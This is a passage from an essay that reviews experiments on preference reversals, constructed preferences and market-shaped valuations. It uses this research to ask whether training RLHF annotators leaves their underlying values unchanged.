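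Lichtenstein and Slovic thought this was typical. In their account, a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards for everything else, usually by too little. The error is small for the safer bet, because the price only has to come down from $4 to about $3.86. For the long shot it has to come down from $16 to about $3.85, so anyone who stops early will overprice it. Someone choosing between the bets doesn't have this starting point, because they can compare the two chances or the two prizes directly.

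The second experiment, with 49 varied pairs of bets, supports this account. When the long shot had a larger possible loss than the safer bet, people chose the safer bet more often, but their prices hardly changed. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, people priced the long shot above the safer bet more often, but their choices hardly changed.

### Circular preferences or mismatched prices

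In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman devised a way to distinguish the two possible causes of a reversal. The woman who chose the safer bet but priced it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5.50 would also choose between each bet and $3.75 in cash. If she prefers the long shot to the cash and the cash to the safer bet, her choices agree with her prices, and her preferences are circular. If she prefers the cash to the long shot, she priced the long shot too high compared with her own choices. If she prefers the safer bet to the cash, she priced the safer bet too low.

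Slovic reports that between 40% and 50% of the response patterns in their study were reversals, about the usual rate. Circular preferences accounted for 10% of these reversals, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is high compared with the person's choices. Slovic points out that the term does not imply that choices reveal the true preference and prices contain all the bias.

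One proposed explanation for why people give so much weight to the prize when they set prices is *scale compatibility*, the idea that a feature of an option counts for more when people have to answer in the same units. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, whereas a probability takes some work to convert into dollars. If this explanation is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money, which the starting-point explanation predicts less directly. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky tested this with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

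Scale compatibility also predicts reversals when the payments are certain. Tversky and his colleagues had people choose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and 74% chose the earlier payment. But when asked what immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75% named a higher sum for the later payment.

Since 24% is still many reversals, compatibility is probably not the whole explanation. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) described a second influence, the *prominence effect*. People give more weight to the most important feature when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another.

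Suppose an employer hiring a typist cares more about accuracy than speed. One candidate types 60 words a minute with 2 errors a page, and another types 80 words a minute. Asked how many errors a page would make the faster typist exactly as good as the slower one, the employer says 5. The employer should then find the slower typist and a faster one who makes 5 errors equally attractive, but the prominence effect makes the employer more likely to choose the slower, more accurate typist. The employer can choose by asking only who is better on what matters most, whereas giving the number requires working out how much speed makes up for an error.

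*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found a similar difference between broader groups of tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the most important feature more often when they chose between options, or judged how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched options or priced them. Ratings fell in between. Companies collect both comparisons and ratings from annotators. An annotator who cares most about accuracy might therefore favour the more accurate of two replies when she compares them, but give the other a higher score when she rates each on its own.

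### How much comes from wavering

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, which could make some reversals look more systematic than they are. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) illustrates this with 100 hypothetical people who have identical, slightly unsteady preferences. When choosing between a safer bet and a long shot, they pick each half of the time, and on average they value both at the same sum. If they are offered somewhat more than that sum, they take the cash over the safer bet 93% of the time but over the long shot only 73% of the time, because they are less sure what the long shot is worth.

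A circle in the usual direction requires three answers: the long shot over the cash, the cash over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot. If the answers are independent, its probability is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 0.126. The probability of the opposite circle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 0.026. Out of 100 people, we would therefore expect 12 or 13 to give the usual circle and 2 or 3 the opposite one, even though nobody's underlying preferences are circular. The simple model of carelessness doesn't predict this imbalance because it treats mistakes as equally likely for both bets.

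Unsteadiness could affect prices in a similar way. Nobody can sensibly ask more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4, but a person who is unsure what the long shot is worth could ask anything up to $16, so her price for it has much more room to be too high.

Loomes and Pogrebna asked people the same questions repeatedly to see how much of the effect would remain. In their second experiment, 184 participants chose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. They also chose between each bet and various sums of cash, four times per sum. The researchers used these cash choices to work out the sum at which each person was about equally likely to take the cash or the bet. Participants also stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider, with no mention of buying or selling. The researchers took the median of these values, which limits the influence of a stray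 answer.

When the researchers worked out values from choices, only 13 of the 184 people had values that conflicted with their usual choice between the bets, 12 of them in the classic direction. A first experiment, with 101 people and a different pair of bets, had found 10 such people, and the conflicts were small. So once the researchers allowed for wavering, 7% to 10% of people showed any sign of circular preferences. This agrees with Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's conclusion that circular preferences play a small part.

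But when people stated what the bets were worth to them, 117 of the 144 who usually chose the safer bet put a higher value on the long shot. That is 81%, the same rate as in the casino. One person reversed in the other direction. If the reversals were mostly noise, taking medians should have removed much of it. The average stated value of the long shot was £18.32, but the researchers inferred a value of £6.55 from people's choices. For the safer bet, the two figures were £8.87 and £8.18.

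Eighty-five people even stated a value above £12 for the long shot, which means they would rather have it than £12 for certain. Yet all eight times they had the choice, they gave up the long shot for only an 80% chance of £12.

People's stated values were also fairly consistent. Those who put a high value on one long shot tended to put a high value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between the stated value of a long shot and the value inferred from the same person's choices was only 0.17. People were fairly consistent both in how they chose and in how they stated values, but neither was a good predictor of the other.

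### Which order should training leave alone?

These experiments provide some of the best support for the separation claim. The same person ranks two options in opposite orders within about an hour, without learning anything new about them, and the interviewed student was as sure of his choice afterwards as before. It would be strange to say that his values changed whenever the experimenter switched from asking for choices to asking for prices.

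Loomes and Pogrebna's design includes something like the return test that the driving-game experiments lacked. Participants made three blocks of choices, with a block of valuations after each of the first two. Of the 117 who reversed, 102 chose the safer bet all eight times, so stating a higher value for the long shot evidently did not shift their choices towards it. People seem to have more than one response rule available, and the question helps determine which one they use. Training might sometimes only get an annotator to use a rule she already has.

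But asking a new question is a much milder intervention than training. The participants stopped pricing when they returned to choosing, whereas the woman who reviews insurance letters applied her employer's rule for a year.

The same results make it harder to say what training is supposed to preserve. Suppose someone teaches the student to price every bet at its average result. His price for the long shot falls from 550 to about 385 and his price for the safer bet from 400 to about 386, so his prices now just barely agree with his choices. If his choices reflected his underlying value, the training has corrected how he sets prices and left the value alone, but if his original prices reflected it, he has learned to misreport it. The same doubt applies to the nine students who changed their answers under questioning, since they may have corrected a mistake or merely satisfied a persistent experimenter.

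Researchers have not settled which answer is true. In their casino report, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that people under strain use strategies that "do an injustice" to an "underlying system of values". This assumes that such a system exists and the prices misrepresent it. Slovic later favoured the view that people often construct a preference while answering. Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as their baseline because most theories start from choices, but they call themselves agnostic about which answers are true.

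This difficulty was easy to miss in the driving game because the researchers had taught everyone what coins and sheep were worth. Students considering the bets were also given all the numbers, but no rule determines how much a 35-in-36 chance of $4 should be worth to a particular student. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues promise not to alter the annotator's reward function. But if her comparisons imply one function and her ratings another, it isn't clear which one they promise not to alter.

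The difficulty doesn't arise for every pair of options. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants responded sensibly to better odds. As the long shot's chance of paying out rose from 10% to 40%, the share of choices that went to the safer bet fell from 97% to 43%. Any reasonable way of asking should favour an option that is clearly better, and researchers can check whether training preserves that order. For closer pairs, designers would first have to say which answers they mean to preserve. They could promise, for instance, that an annotator will make the same uninstructed choices between replies after the training as before. This promise is narrower than leaving her values untouched, but researchers could test it.

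## What an underlying value could be

Suppose designers promise an annotator that her work won't change the choices she makes without instructions, but it does. She has always preferred warm messages to short ones, and she spends a month comparing chatbot replies for a company that puts brevity above warmth. By the end of the month, she also puts brevity first at home, where nobody pays her or checks her answers. She answers a friend's long account of a bad week in two lines, and she has told her own chatbot to drop the pleasantries. Her choices have changed, but whether her values have changed depends on what a value is.

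In 1990, Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old baseball joke to distinguish three views of what values are. Three umpires explain how they judge a pitch. The first says "I call them as I see them", the second "I call them as they are", and the third "They ain't nothing till I call them." Likewise, people may have values in the way they have a body temperature, and report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. They may know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or they may construct their values when asked. Tversky and Thaler thought the research on preference reversals fitted this last view best.

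If pitches are strikes or balls before anyone calls them, training umpires to call fewer strikes can change the calls without changing the pitches. People who make the separation claim think of annotators' values and answers this way. But if a pitch is neither a strike nor a ball until the umpire calls it, there is no earlier fact for the training to leave unchanged. The claim isn't helped by supposing that people know their values directly, either. Someone who knows her values as she knows that 6 × 7 = 42 will report them correctly whenever she is sincere, so a sincere new answer must mean a new value. Direct knowledge is also hard to reconcile with the student who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other, because he meant both answers.

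### A stored ranking

A precise version of the body-temperature view in economics is that each person has a complete and stable ranking of the options, which a good question reveals. In *Knowing What You Want* (2011), first published in 1980, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein called this "an article of faith" among people who study values, and said these researchers treated their questions as "neutral tools". Few behavioural economists would now call the questions neutral, but many still hope to remove the distortion and recover the underlying ranking.

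*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines a programme whose followers treat inconsistent decisions as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. In one proposal, a doctor has to pick a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor uses the answers to estimate how far the patient misjudged probabilities and gave extra weight to losses, removes both effects, and acts on the preferences that remain.

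If people have such a ranking, "untouched" means that the training leaves every pair of messages in the same order. To check this, an experimenter has to know which answers are distorted. That is sometimes easy, as when energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices and a customer picks the more expensive tariff. She has surely made a mistake by her own standards. Infante and colleagues contrast this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who received a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

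The annotator's case is more like the mugs. Perhaps her liking for warmth was real and the job has distorted it. Or perhaps she wrote long, warm messages for years because everyone around her did, and the job has freed her to write as she likes.

Infante and colleagues also doubt that removing people's mistakes would uncover a ranking at all. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If they don't, he can take whichever is at the front without making any error. Economists who assume he must have a fixed preference are assuming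 what Infante and colleagues call an inner rational agent, a perfect reasoner trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. No known psychology supports such an agent. The annotator could similarly know exactly how each friend would take each message and still not know how many extra words a little warmth is worth.

One can defend purification without assuming an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, proposes that a person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were consistent and otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This definition makes no claim about a hidden process of reasoning. Beck recognises that several consistent sets of attitudes may be equally close to the actual ones. Thorough training raises another problem. If a trained annotator now favours brevity at work, at home and in everything she reads, her preferences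 may already be consistent. Purification would then change nothing, and the trained preference would count as her own.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have exact preferences but points out that they may not have them. Suppose someone wants a tasteful flat. Replacing one ornate golden door handle will never turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, though replacing enough fixtures will. Her wish is vague, and neither it nor the theory of rational choice determines exactly where to draw the line. "Warm" is also vague, since deleting one friendly word never makes a warm message cold. The annotator may never have had an exchange rate between warmth and words. If so, the company has given her a ranking of the closer pairs rather than replaced an old one.

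An experimenter could look for gaps in a person's ranking before training starts. Suppose the person can't choose between a warm reply and a short one. The experimenter then cuts ten words from the warm reply without making it any colder. If the person had valued the two replies exactly equally, she should now prefer the warm one. If she still can't choose, she probably had no exact ranking for training to preserve.

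### A few basic values

In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* His answer was that people "must construct specific preferences from more basic values", as *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) later put it. Nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so people have to infer it from cues, which may come from those who want to help them or manipulate them. A skilled advertiser, for example, can get customers to convince *themselves* that they want a product.

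This makes the separation claim easier to believe. The annotator may value kindness to her friends as much as ever, like a letter reviewer who still wants customers to understand. If so, her basic values are untouched, and the guidelines about busy readers have only taught her to infer that a short reply is kinder than a long, warm one.

An experimenter could check this with questions that don't involve length, such as whether she would give up a Saturday to sit with the same friend. She should also mind if the friend said the two-line reply had hurt.

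It is hard to say which values are basic. If warmth is one of them, and not just a means to kindness, then the training has reordered the annotator's basic values after all. The best-known list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Basic Values, Career Orientations, and Career Anchors* describes it as having ten values, including benevolence, achievement and conformity but not warmth or brevity. The annotator could give the same answers to a survey of those ten values before and after the job, however much her messages had changed.

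This version of the claim also doesn't help designers much, because the algorithm learns from the labeller's judgments about which of two replies is better. A month of labelling leaves "be kind" unchanged partly because that value is too general to settle such judgments.

### Dispositions across many situations

Schwartz defines values as beliefs about desirable goals or behaviour that "transcend specific situations", guide how people judge things, and vary in importance. They involve feelings and actions as well as thoughts. One could go further and say that a value is just a broad pattern of thoughts, feelings and actions. On this view, valuing warmth means enjoying it, missing it when it is absent, choosing it even when that means giving up something else, and defending it when somebody calls it a waste of time.

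If a value is only a pattern in what a person chooses and feels, there is nothing behind the pattern for training to leave alone. An annotator who picks short replies on the company's screen and nowhere else has kept her values, because that screen is a tiny part of her life. Once she also trims her messages to friends and gets impatient with theirs, a large part of the pattern has changed, so her values have changed, at least in part. If a long letter from her mother still delights her, she values warmth more in what she receives than in what she writes. Someone who holds this view can accept the separation claim for narrow changes in expression but not for wide ones.

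This view is the easiest to test, because it concerns only what an experimenter can observe. The experimenter could compare messages she wrote before and after the job, or have her keep a diary of what annoyed her. But a disposition can be present without showing. A glass wrapped in towels is still fragile, even though it doesn't break when it falls. In the same way, a new habit might hide her liking for warmth, which might reappear after two weeks' holiday. The experimenter would have to wait to find out, and there is no sharp point at which a hidden disposition becomes a lost one.

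### What a person stands by on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. His example is an addict who gives in to a craving for a drug but wishes that the craving did not move him. Some later writers hold that a person's values are what she identifies with or endorses when she thinks about it, whatever she does. In medical ethics, *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* similarly distinguishes a patient's values, which are fairly stable and "affirmed as a person's own", from her preferences, which she forms as she learns about her options.

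On this view, her behaviour at home isn't enough to show whether her values have changed. If she rereads her two-line reply a week later and winces, she is rather like the addict, and the training has changed her conduct but not her values. If she thinks the reply was just right, her values have changed. The psychologists Baron and Leshner, who studied values that people say they would never trade for anything else, make a related point. People surely violate such values, but when they find out they have, they may regret the act and keep the value.

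To check this, we could ask her to judge both kinds of message when she has time to think and is away from the company. She may judge them by a standard the job has given her, so it would help to also ask her beforehand, "Would you like to become someone who prefers short replies to her friends?" If she says no before the month and yes after it, her endorsement has changed along with her behaviour. That alone wouldn't show which answer was wiser, since she may have learned something at work.

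Reflection may also create the preference it seems to reveal. Infante and colleagues discuss a case from the statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found the modern theory of rational choice. Somebody draws one of 100 lottery tickets, and the four gambles pay as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
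| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage first met these gambles as plain probabilities, without the tickets. Like many people, he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because Gamble 1 would make him rich for certain, and he preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The table shows why these preferences conflict with his own theory. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so they shouldn't affect either choice. Without them, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. Anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should therefore prefer 3 to 4.

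To decide which preference to give up, Savage asked himself whether he would swap an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he switched to Gamble 3 and felt he had "corrected an error". But he could have become just as consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching to Gamble 2. He relied on the comparison he felt surest about, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this led him to the one correct answer.

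The annotator's reflection could depend on its starting point in the same way. She may end up endorsing brevity if she begins by recalling a friend who never reads past the first line, but warmth if she begins with the letter she reread after her father died. An experimenter could test this by assigning the starting question at random. If annotators' final views depended heavily on that question, it would be hard to argue that they had only discovered what they already valued.

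### Three ways the month could end

These views disagree about whether the training changed the annotator's values, partly because the case so far leaves out what she thinks of her new habit. Like the letter reviewer, she could be left with a reflex for short replies that she regrets, a new belief that they are kinder to busy friends, or a new value of brevity for its own sake, even if it hurts.

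| If a value is... | She regrets it | She is persuaded | She is converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored ranking of messages | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| One of a few basic values | No | No | Yes |
| A broad pattern of dispositions | Partly | Largely | Yes |
| What she endorses on reflection | No | Yes for brevity, no for kindness | Yes |

The definitions agree about the convert, who becomes indifferent to her friends' feelings. But a month of labelling seems more likely to leave someone with a habit or a new opinion about readers, and the definitions disagree about whether either is a change in values. A company that says it has left its annotators' values alone therefore needs to say what it means by a value.

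### What people construct their answers from

The table omits the view that a value doesn't exist until someone is asked about it, just as the umpire thinks a pitch is nothing until he calls it. If that view is right, the annotator had no value for brevity between one question and the next, so the question of whether training changed it has no answer. The separation claim would then be empty rather than false.

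Evidence for this view also comes from choices that don't involve bets. Slovic reports an experiment in which people compared cleaner air with a better computer, and 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. He concludes that when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". One way they do this is to look for a description of the problem that makes one option plainly better.

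But people have to build their answers out of something. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, advised economists who survey the public about wetlands or clean water to act "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value". They accepted that people have strong feelings about such things, though rarely as a sum of money. A price built this way is defensible only if it reflects something the person already cares about.

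*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on research into political opinion to describe one form these materials might take. A person holds many considerations relevant to an issue, some of them conflicting, and answers from whichever come to mind. Different ones come to mind on different days, so her answers vary even though the considerations she holds stay the same.

Some judgments are also too stable for full constructivism to explain. According to *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, people's broad life values are typically stable, and fundamental changes take years. Narrower preferences can also show some agreement across methods. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults divided coins among types of social media content in a survey and arranged a feed for themselves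 in an interview. The order implied by the coins was closer to the feed they arranged than to one designed to maximise engagement. The study was small, and some participants may have tried to match their survey answers, but one would not expect this result if each method produced a preference from nothing.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from AI systems with how they judge the systems' replies. People's stated preferences about length tracked how much weight they gave length in their judgments. People differed consistently in how they weighted features of replies, but estimates for individuals were hard to reproduce from short records. It would therefore be easier to show that training had shifted a large group towards brevity than that it had shifted one annotator.

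A constructivist can reply that none of this proves that people store preferences, because someone who builds her answer from the same materials in the same way will give the same answer each time. This seems right, but it doesn't save the separation claim, since the materials can change too. A month of labelling leaves the annotator with many memories in which the short reply was the better one, and with practised reasons for thinking so. If these come to mind when she answers her friend, the job has changed what she will prefer, whether or not she had a stored preference.

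## Practice in pricing and trading

A month of comparing replies also gives an annotator practice, and practice often makes people's answers more consistent. A company might take this as a sign that training helps annotators find out what they want. Economists have argued over a similar question about markets, because people who trade the same thing repeatedly often become more consistent.

Charles Plott, one of the two economists who had hoped to discredit the research on preference reversals, offered an explanation in 1996 called the *discovered preference hypothesis*. It holds that people have preferences but don't immediately know what these imply in an unfamiliar task. They learn this through "a process of reflection and practice" (quoted in Tufano 2008, *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*). Their early answers contain mistakes, but with practice their answers come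 to reveal what they wanted all along. In the earlier notation, practice would improve f and leave v unchanged. This is the most attractive version of the separation claim, because training would help the annotator report her own values more accurately.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), tested this idea against a rival, the *shaping hypothesis*, that people move their valuations towards the prices they have seen, even when those prices carry no information about how much they will like the thing. If so, a trader becomes consistent because she has adopted a standard from the market.

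Both hypotheses predict that answers will settle down, so settled answers can't decide between them. They differ about what happens when researchers divide people at random among many small markets for the same thing:

| | Discovery | Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within a market | May rise or fall | Falls |
| Differences between the markets' averages | Do not grow | May grow |
| Effect of a misleading early price | Wears off | May last |

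This test requires goods for which other people's prices provide no useful information. A house wouldn't work because a high price suggests that someone else would pay a lot for it later. Experimenters have therefore used unpleasant drinks, loud noises and lottery tickets that people can't resell.

### What the auctions reward

Suppose five people each own the same kind of lottery ticket and take part in a *median-price auction*. Everyone writes down an asking price, and the middle one becomes the market price. The two who asked for less sell their tickets at that price, and the other three keep theirs.

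Ana's ticket is worth £5 to her, and the others ask £4, £6, £7 and £9. If she asks £5, the middle price is £6, so she sells for £1 more than it is worth to her. If she asks £8, the middle price becomes £7 and she keeps the ticket, although she would gladly have taken £7. Asking too little could make her sell for less than £5. Her asking price affects whether she sells but not what she receives if she does, so she does best by asking what the ticket is worth to her.

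Ana missed a sale by asking £7, so she has a reason to ask for less in the next round. Economists call this *market discipline*, and it is the most plausible way for a market to help people discover their preferences. But it corrects only some mistakes. If she had asked £5.50, she would still have sold at £6 and had nothing to regret. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that market discipline should therefore remove errors from the market price before it removes them from everybody's answers.

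Many experimenters have used a *second-price auction* instead. When people are selling, whoever asks least sells at the second-lowest asking price. When they are buying, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. This rule also rewards honesty, but in a large group it produces low selling prices and high buying prices.

### Evidence that people discover their preferences

People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Isoni (2011), in *The Willingness-To-Accept/Willingness-To-Pay Disparity in Repeated Markets*, cites a review of 45 studies in which the typical selling price was 2.6 times the buying price. If something is worth one sum to a person, the two prices should be about equal.

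The prices people ask as sellers and offer as buyers often move closer together in repeated auctions. *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. People with more market experience were less inclined to overvalue things merely because they owned them. A further experiment indicated that the experience itself played a significant part, although experienced traders might also have been more consistent to begin with.

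Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) suspected that the gap between buying and selling prices came from misunderstanding. They trained people in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice with lotteries and kept their decisions anonymous. People then put about the same price on a mug whether they were buying or selling it.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) replied that the same procedure had not closed the gap for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler had collected the lottery data but left them out of their paper, and a new experiment again found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs. If people had merely misunderstood the procedure, the training should have closed the gap for lotteries too. Even for mugs, equal buying and selling prices don't show that people valued the mug at that price before the training.

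Some evidence from preference reversals also supports discovery. James Cox and David Grether (1996) had people price bets in repeated second-price selling auctions. Reversals became somewhat less frequent, and the usual kind (choosing the safer bet but pricing the long shot higher) became less dominant. But Loomes and colleagues note that people's asking prices also followed the market prices they had seen earlier, which are low in a second-price selling auction. The price of a long shot with a large prize has more room to fall, so people who simply followed the market would cut that price most, and many reversals would disappear.

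Shaping could close the gap between buying and selling prices in the same way. If sellers drift towards a low market price and buyers towards a high one, their prices will meet even if nobody has discovered anything. Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler (2001) tested this with coffee mugs and groups of ten. In their second-price auctions, selling prices fell and buying prices rose. They then used the ninth-lowest asking price and the ninth-highest bid, which made the market price high for sellers and low for buyers. Selling prices now rose and buying prices fell, so practice made people less consistent.

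Isoni points out another awkward result from that study. Sellers asked for more under the ninth-price rule from the first round, before they had seen any market price, and did so even when they took part in both auctions at once. They seem to have guessed what market price each rule would produce and set their asking prices to match.

The median-price rule avoids this bias, because the market price comes from the middle of the group whether people are buying or selling. In a 2007 study by Loomes and colleagues that used this rule, 175 students traded a safer bet (an 81% chance of £4) and a long shot (a 19% chance of £18) over six rounds, and later chose between them. As the market discipline hypothesis predicts, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, and by the last round it was no longer significant in the market prices.

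Reversals were more persistent. Based on selling prices from the first round, 49 people reversed in the usual direction and 10 in the opposite one. Based on those from the sixth round, 42 people reversed in the usual direction and 19 in the opposite one, so the split was more even but the total was slightly higher. Reversals based on buying prices barely changed. If trading generally revealed people's true preferences, it is hard to see why it would correct one inconsistency and leave the other.

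### Groups that settle on different prices

In the 2003 experiment, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden put owners of a valuable lottery ticket and owners of a poor one into the same median-price auctions. The market price tended to be high when most of the group had the valuable ticket and low when most had the poor one. Other people's tickets shouldn't affect what one's own is worth, but according to Isoni, people's valuations moved toward the price they saw.

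Tufano compared 32 markets, with 200 students in total, using a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. After tasting it, the students named the payment they would need to drink another 60 ml. In each of six rounds, those who had asked for less than the middle price drank the 60 ml and were paid the middle price.

In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in students' asking prices. Random assignment alone would produce about 16%, because small groups always differ a little by chance. By the sixth round, differences between markets accounted for 57%, as students within each market had come to agree while the markets had drifted apart. Someone watching a single market would have seen students converge on what looked like the true price of a nasty drink, but that price differed between markets.

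Some of this movement might still be discovery, since market discipline also tends to move people's asking prices towards the market price. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) separated discovery from shaping. They gave some people a poor ticket, with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9, and others a much better one. They mixed the owners so that the middle price always fell between £7 and £9. Most owners of the poor ticket sold in every round for far more than it was worth, so they never missed a sale they would have wanted and had no mistake to correct.

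They raised their asking prices anyway, from an average of £4.64 in the first round to £5.67 in the eighth. In markets where everybody had the poor ticket, the average fell from £4.25 to £3.83.

The researchers then moved the people who had seen high prices into new groups where everyone had the poor ticket. Their average asking price dropped to £5.35 before they had seen any price in the new group. Market discipline now applied to them, and over eight more rounds the market price fell to £4.42, still significantly above the £3.68 in the markets where no one had seen the high prices. Moving people in this way resembles the return test for a change of value, and their prices returned only partway.

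Even the layout of a question had a lasting effect. Before trading another ticket, people predicted its price in a different group by choosing from a list of ranges. One list started at "£20 or more" and the other at £1 to £2. People who saw the first list predicted higher prices and then asked for more themselves, with a median of £10.05 against £5.40 for the second list. After eight rounds of trading, the average market price was £6.33 for the first list and £4.38 for the second.

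These results don't fit either hypothesis in its extreme form. If people had no prior preferences at all, it would be hard to explain why those who had learned to ask high prices lowered them as soon as they joined a new group. Isoni and colleagues suggest that people may know only roughly what a ticket is worth to them. Suppose Ana is sure that a ticket is worth more than £3 and less than £5 but can't be more exact. If the market has led her to ask £6, lost sales will bring her back towards £5. Between £3 and £5, she has no clear mistake to correct, and the prices she has seen can determine what she asks. Practice would then both help her discover the range and influence the price she chooses within it.

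### Consistency on the way to something else

In a repeated market, people may become consistent only temporarily. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that "just enough" market experience removed the usual preference reversals, but the opposite reversal appeared with further experience.

They found strong evidence that people lowered their valuations after bad outcomes and little evidence that they followed market prices. Isoni, however, interprets the same study as showing some movement towards market prices. Lowering valuations after bad outcomes would explain the new reversal fairly well. A long shot usually loses, so people who keep playing it have many occasions to lower their price for it. That price starts too high to agree with their choices, falls until it agrees, and then keeps falling. If the experimenters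 had stopped while the two agreed, people would have appeared to have discovered their preferences.

Experimenters can make people consistent faster by penalising inconsistency. Chu and Chu (1990) forced people whose preferences reversed to make the cycle of trades that Lichtenstein had only demonstrated to her student, and took their money each time. People soon stopped reversing, and the effect carried over to new bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that it even carried over to imaginary lotteries whose prizes were experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Loomes and colleagues report that people changed mainly by putting lower values on long shots. They may have realised that they had been overvaluing long shots, or learned that stating high prices for them loses money.

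Repetition without such penalties or market prices seems to reduce reversals much less. In Loomes and Pogrebna's study, reversals remained common even though people answered the same questions several times, so feedback matters at least as much as practice. Annotators usually get feedback from a reviewer or an answer key, both provided by the company.

### An arbitrary first number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested whether people's valuations could be orderly but rest on an arbitrary starting point. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their US social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Each of these answers had some chance of determining a real purchase, under a rule that rewarded honesty.

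The table gives average prices for four of the products.

| Last two digits | Average wine | Rare wine | Trackball | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $11.73 | $8.64 | $16.09 |
| Second fifth | $14.45 | $22.45 | $11.82 | $26.82 |
| Middle fifth | $12.55 | $18.09 | $13.45 | $29.27 |
| Fourth fifth | $15.45 | $24.55 | $21.18 | $34.55 |
| Highest fifth | $27.91 | $37.55 | $26.18 | $55.64 |

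Students with the highest numbers offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. But in every row, students offered more for the rare wine than for the average one and more for the keyboard than for the trackball, so a researcher who saw only one row would think they had settled preferences.

Ariely and colleagues explain this with a range of acceptable prices, much like Ana's. Suppose a student would pay between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If she is asked whether she would buy the average wine for $25, she could answer yes or no. If she says yes, the rare wine must then be worth more than $25 to her too. So her first answer is partly arbitrary, but her later answers are consistent with it.

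The students may not have known the products well enough, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise that everyone heard before pricing it. The researchers asked some of 132 participants whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the payment they would need for noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them did not shrink over nine rounds.

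The order in which people priced the noises also mattered when the stakes were higher and the noises longer. Half of 90 students priced noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds in that order, and the other half priced them from longest to shortest. The first group asked for an average of $5.56 to hear the 300-second noise, and the second asked for $3.65. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but each adjusted from the first price it had given.

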